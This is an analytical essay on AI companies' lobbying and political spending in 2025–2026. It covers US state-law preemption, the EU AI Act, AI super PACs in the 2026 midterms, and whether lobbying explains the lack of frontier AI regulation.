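The larger published totals measure different things. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* counts what lobbying firms earned from AI work, while Particle.news' *Report Finds Big Tech Spent Record $71 Million on Lobbying in 2025* gives the amount eight companies spent on lobbying, as counted by Issue One, a political reform group.

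| Total | Period | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $5.8 million | July–September 2026 | Lobbying on all subjects in the filings of Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI |
| $7.5 million | July–September 2026 | The same three companies, as counted by the Project On Government Oversight (POGO) |
| $20 million | January–March 2026 | Lobbying on all subjects by 11 technology companies |
| $71 million | 2025 | Lobbying on all subjects by eight technology companies |
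| Almost $130 million | 2025 | Washington lobbyists' earnings from AI-related work |

The last two rows overlap, so adding them would count some money twice. Infobae attributes the gap between the first two rows to accounting, because Nvidia reports under a tax-code definition of lobbying and the others report under the lobbying statute. This difference means Nvidia's figure isn't comparable with theirs, but it doesn't fully explain why POGO's total is higher. Most of the extra money may be Nvidia's, since POGO puts Nvidia's 2025 spending at $6 million, while Issue One counted almost $5 million.

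The filings list the subjects a company lobbied on, but according to Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026), they do not show whether it supported or opposed a bill, or whether it succeeded. Anthropic listed export controls, children's online safety and data centres' electricity costs. OpenAI listed oversight of AI safety, cybersecurity tests for frontier models and antitrust protection for companies that share information. Seeking antitrust protection could be self-serving, but the protection might also remove one of the legal obstacles to developers coordinating on safety.

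AI companies also lobby for government help. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, says in PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026) that the lobbying has been as much about industrial policy as about deterring regulation.

### The fight over state AI laws

Much of the industry's effort has gone into preemption, under which a federal law overrides state laws. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, argues that conflicting state rules burden companies that operate nationally, especially small ones. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports Schruers's example of online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal data they could use to do it. Schruers also warns that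 some services may withdraw from states where compliance is too difficult, which is a mild version of the threat to withhold a product.

The case for a single national standard has some merit, but such a standard could be strict or lax. The trade group CCIA estimates that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and the estimate rests on the CCIA's own assumptions.

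Industry lobbying against state AI laws has mostly failed in legislatures. On 1 July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. In 2026 the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed a broad AI bill in Connecticut and asked the governor to veto it, but he signed it.

Supporters of preemption did better with the executive branch. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws, and barred states with "onerous" ones from some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a statement that federal rules would implicitly override a law like Colorado's where the two conflict. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center argues that neither the president nor the agency has the authority to erase state law, according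 to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

Colorado comes closest to meeting the tests for capture. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over the state's 2024 AI Act, and before any court had ruled, the legislature replaced it with a weaker law based on giving notice. Butler's group says the new law drops many important safety and testing requirements, so policy moved in the industry's direction and a company acted to move it. The cause is less certain, because Governor Jared Polis had expressed reservations about the original law when he signed it. The original law also dealt mainly with automated decisions on matters such as jobs and loans, and only indirectly with frontier development.

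The main bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. The sponsors' June draft would have suspended state rules for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). "Three years is a lifetime in AI," said Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah who opposes broad preemption.

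The July bill would have barred states from placing new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, the main subjects of the frontier laws in California and New York. On 19 November, after Democrats won both houses, Trahan published an outline that replaces this ban with a federal minimum, so states could keep more protective laws. She has not released the full text. Its wording will matter because somebody will have to decide whether a state law that differs from the federal one is more protective.

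### Lobbying in Brussels

An expert in the study by Wei and colleagues said that 77% of the registered meetings on AI that senior European Commission members held in 2023 were with industry. The figure comes from Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying. It measures industry's access to the Commission, which may not have led to influence over the rules.

OpenAI argued in 2022 that the AI Act should not treat its general-purpose systems as high-risk in themselves, according to documents Time magazine obtained from the European Commission. By the following year, its chief executive, Sam Altman, was publicly calling for regulation. One European expert told Wei and colleagues that the industry also tried to widen the Act's exemption for open-source models and raise the computing threshold, so that fewer models would count as advanced.

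Cédric O, a former senior French official known for criticising the technology industry, co-founded the French developer Mistral and then lobbied for a provision that would exempt the company. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for general-purpose models and proposed codes of conduct instead.

The lobbying only partly succeeded. The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose AI models are binding, but it relieves open-source models below the systemic-risk level of some paperwork. That relief suited Mistral, but it may also have been sensible, since smaller models pose less danger. This makes regulatory capture hard to prove without first agreeing on what the public interest is.

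The EU's amending law of 2026, which postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems, was a clearer gain for business. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, published a letter asking for a two-year pause in the Act's duties for high-risk systems and general-purpose models. The Commission refused, but that November it proposed to delay the high-risk rules until December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

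The companies got the delay they asked for, but lobbying may not have been the main reason. The technical standards needed to comply with the high-risk rules were late, and several governments also wanted more time. More importantly for frontier AI, the law kept the duties for general-purpose models and the date on which the Commission could start enforcing them, so the companies did not get the other half of their request.

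### The 2026 midterms

Two networks of super PACs fought over AI policy in the November 2026 US elections. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a national standard that overrides state laws, while Public First wants stricter rules. Most of the spending figures and results in the table come from a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit, and the fundraising totals come from Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026).

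| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main backers | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman | Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei |
| Raised | $125 million | $80 million, half of it from Anthropic |
| Spent | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Bores primary | About $8 million against him | About $15 million for him |
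| Congressional candidates elected | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled | 10 of 17 |

By these figures, the networks together spent at least $117 million. Other counts are much lower. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, cites a tracker's total of $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, counted $50.7 million for the two networks in the primaries alone.

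These totals can all be roughly right. The two lower ones count spending on races for Congress, but the networks also spent money elsewhere, including more than $2 million on advertising for Florida's Republican candidate for governor. Public First's own total may also include advertising about issues. Anthropic gave millions to a non-profit associated with the network on condition that none of it was spent on elections, so the amount raised is an especially poor measure of spending on candidates.

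The biggest contest was the June primary in New York's 12th district, which accounted for about $21 million of that $50.7 million. Leading the Future wanted to defeat Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act, and he lost even though his supporters outspent his opponents. The industry's money may have helped defeat one advocate of regulation, but the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety.

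The money could still have influenced other legislators. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, quoted in the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, says the network wanted to intimidate lawmakers into staying away from AI safety. Election results would not show whether a legislator had dropped a bill for fear of an $8 million campaign.

If that was the plan, it had drawbacks. Brockman abandoned a second donation of $25 million after OpenAI employees protested, and Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, said he would not give again. The networks also largely avoided contested races afterwards. Sledge found that by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to such races in the general election.

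The largest exception was South Carolina, where two committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million (Bloomberg reported "more than $4.1 million") supporting Darline Graham, a Republican senator. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline", although Trump had won the state by 18 points in 2024. AI does not explain the whole result, because Democrats also won many races where AI money played no part. In the new Congress they will hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats and at least 259 in the House.

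The difference between Leading the Future's 85% success rate and Public First's 59% mostly reflects the candidates each network chose. A group that backs 40 candidates who each have a 95% chance of winning and eight who each have a 40% chance should expect about 41 of the 48 to win, or 85%, even if its money changes no votes. Leading the Future spent widely on safe seats, and most of the candidates it backed in competitive races lost.

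A lobby can spend effectively in the primaries for safe seats, because few people vote in them. When one party is sure to win in November, its primary chooses the legislator. Some of the candidates who received support were already favourites in their primaries, though. Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC* (2026) describes support for front-runners in Louisiana and Oklahoma, whom Trump had endorsed, and for Obernolte in California.

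Donors who back a likely winner may get a hearing, but that doesn't guarantee agreement. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of the network's main beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails. Byron Donalds, the Florida candidate it advertised for, endorsed state AI regulations that the network's donors opposed.

### A divided industry

Anthropic and the president of OpenAI funded opposite sides in these elections. Lau, Tolentino and Lennett (2025) reported in *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Meta had set up its own super PACs. The companies' interests also differ on export controls. Nvidia earns more if it can sell more chips to China, while Anthropic has publicly supported tighter controls.

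Such divisions can strengthen a government. Culpepper describes how British banks, once they realised after the financial crisis that the government would impose structural reforms, stopped defending their common interests and concentrated on their individual problems. A president who wanted a frontier AI law could similarly ally with Anthropic against the developers that oppose such a law. The division is limited, however, because both networks promote AI and disagreed mainly about safeguards and state laws rather than a ceiling on training.

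Critics of Anthropic's support for regulation say that leading developers want rules in order to shut out rivals. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because it keeps competitors out. Requiring a licence to train AI models would be a classic example, since an established company can afford the lawyers and a newcomer may not be able to.

Only three of the experts in the study by Wei and colleagues discussed using AI policy to affect competition. One said that barriers to entry are irrelevant when a training run costs a billion dollars, because anyone able to pay for that can also afford the paperwork. The frontier laws also exempt small companies. California's main duties apply only above $500 million in revenue, and the FRONTIER Act covers only developers with very large training runs.

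This reply is convincing for a start-up that builds on somebody else's model, but less so for a well-funded company about to cross the threshold. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want the law to require what they already do, so that only competitors have to change. A group that releases open weights would also find it harder than Anthropic to comply with a rule requiring control over a model after release.

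A rule that benefits Anthropic can still be a good rule. Carpenter and Moss criticise economists who infer a regulation's purpose from who gains by it, because almost any regulation makes somebody richer. A requirement to contain dangerous agents could protect the public and also cost Anthropic's competitors more than it costs Anthropic. Accusations of regulatory capture deserve scrutiny too, since Wei and colleagues note that companies sometimes make them to serve their own interests.

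### From Congress to the negotiating table

In Putnam's two-level game, lobbying at home can narrow the range of agreements a country will ratify. American procedure helps opponents do this. Even an agreement that avoids a treaty vote may need an ordinary bill to implement it, and passing one generally takes 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, made the same point about any AI regulation. With 56 seats, Democrats would need at least four Republican votes, and many more to override a presidential veto.

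An industry that wants nothing to happen has an easier job than one that wants a new law, so the losses on preemption do not prove that the companies are weak. They failed to get Congress to override the states, but Congress has also failed to pass a federal safety law that they might have opposed. However, a bill can also die because legislators disagree or run out of time, and Carpenter and Moss list the filibuster and the veto among the reasons why policy stays the same without capture.

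Companies can also ask their own government to fight foreign rules. Culpepper describes how American technology firms in Ireland came to depend on the Irish government to defend their interests in EU negotiations, which governments of different parties did because the economy relied on those firms. France similarly defended Mistral's interests in its position on the AI Act. In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Meta would work with President Trump to resist foreign governments that were going after American companies. He mainly meant rules on speech, but the same request would work against the AI Act's fines.

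This second route could damage an agreement more than the first. If lobbying only blocked ratification in Washington, other governments could go ahead without the United States and apply their rules to American developers that sell abroad. If the United States also retaliates on behalf of those developers, as it threatened to do over the global minimum tax, other governments have to weigh the benefits of a rule against the cost of a trade dispute.

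Companies can also lobby for stricter rules, as DuPont did when it came to support limits on CFCs. But an AI developer has less reason to lobby for a ceiling on training, which would limit its own best product.

### How much lobbying explains

Some American policy decisions in 2026 are hard to explain as the result of company wishes. The Commerce Department made Anthropic's best models unavailable for 18 days. The administration restricted rentals of chips that Nvidia would like its customers to use. After several developers' chief executives called for a slower pace, Trump threatened companies that tried to slow down.

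There are two reasons not to dismiss lobbying on these grounds. First, Wei and colleagues report that companies that support regulation commonly say one thing in public and another in private. Second, the most influential people may be investors rather than developers. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116 million in this election cycle, mainly to Republicans. That is far more than a developer spends on lobbying in a year, although people give to parties for many reasons.

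Agenda-setting is even harder to rule out. In early 2024 the experts described companies telling policymakers that regulation would help China win, and the administration now makes much the same argument. But American officials had their own reasons to fear a Chinese lead, and have acted on that fear in ways that cost Nvidia money. The companies probably reinforced a belief many officials already held.

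China's leaders do not need campaign donations from DeepSeek, yet they have also made no public offer to limit capability. Chinese companies have other ways to influence their government, but American-style lobbying cannot explain why both host states hold back from limiting capability. The fear of losing a lead, or of never catching up, applies to both.

On this evidence, lobbying probably explains a fair amount of why the United States still has no federal law for frontier developers, but little of why it refuses to negotiate a limit with China. The two are connected, because a government that cannot require incident reports at home has less to offer other countries. The Congress that meets in January will be a better test of the companies' influence than the elections were. The public may follow the vote on whether states keep their powers, but far fewer people will follow the drafting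 of rules on what counts as an incident and who may audit a developer. Culpepper's theory implies that the companies have their best chance of getting what they want in that drafting.
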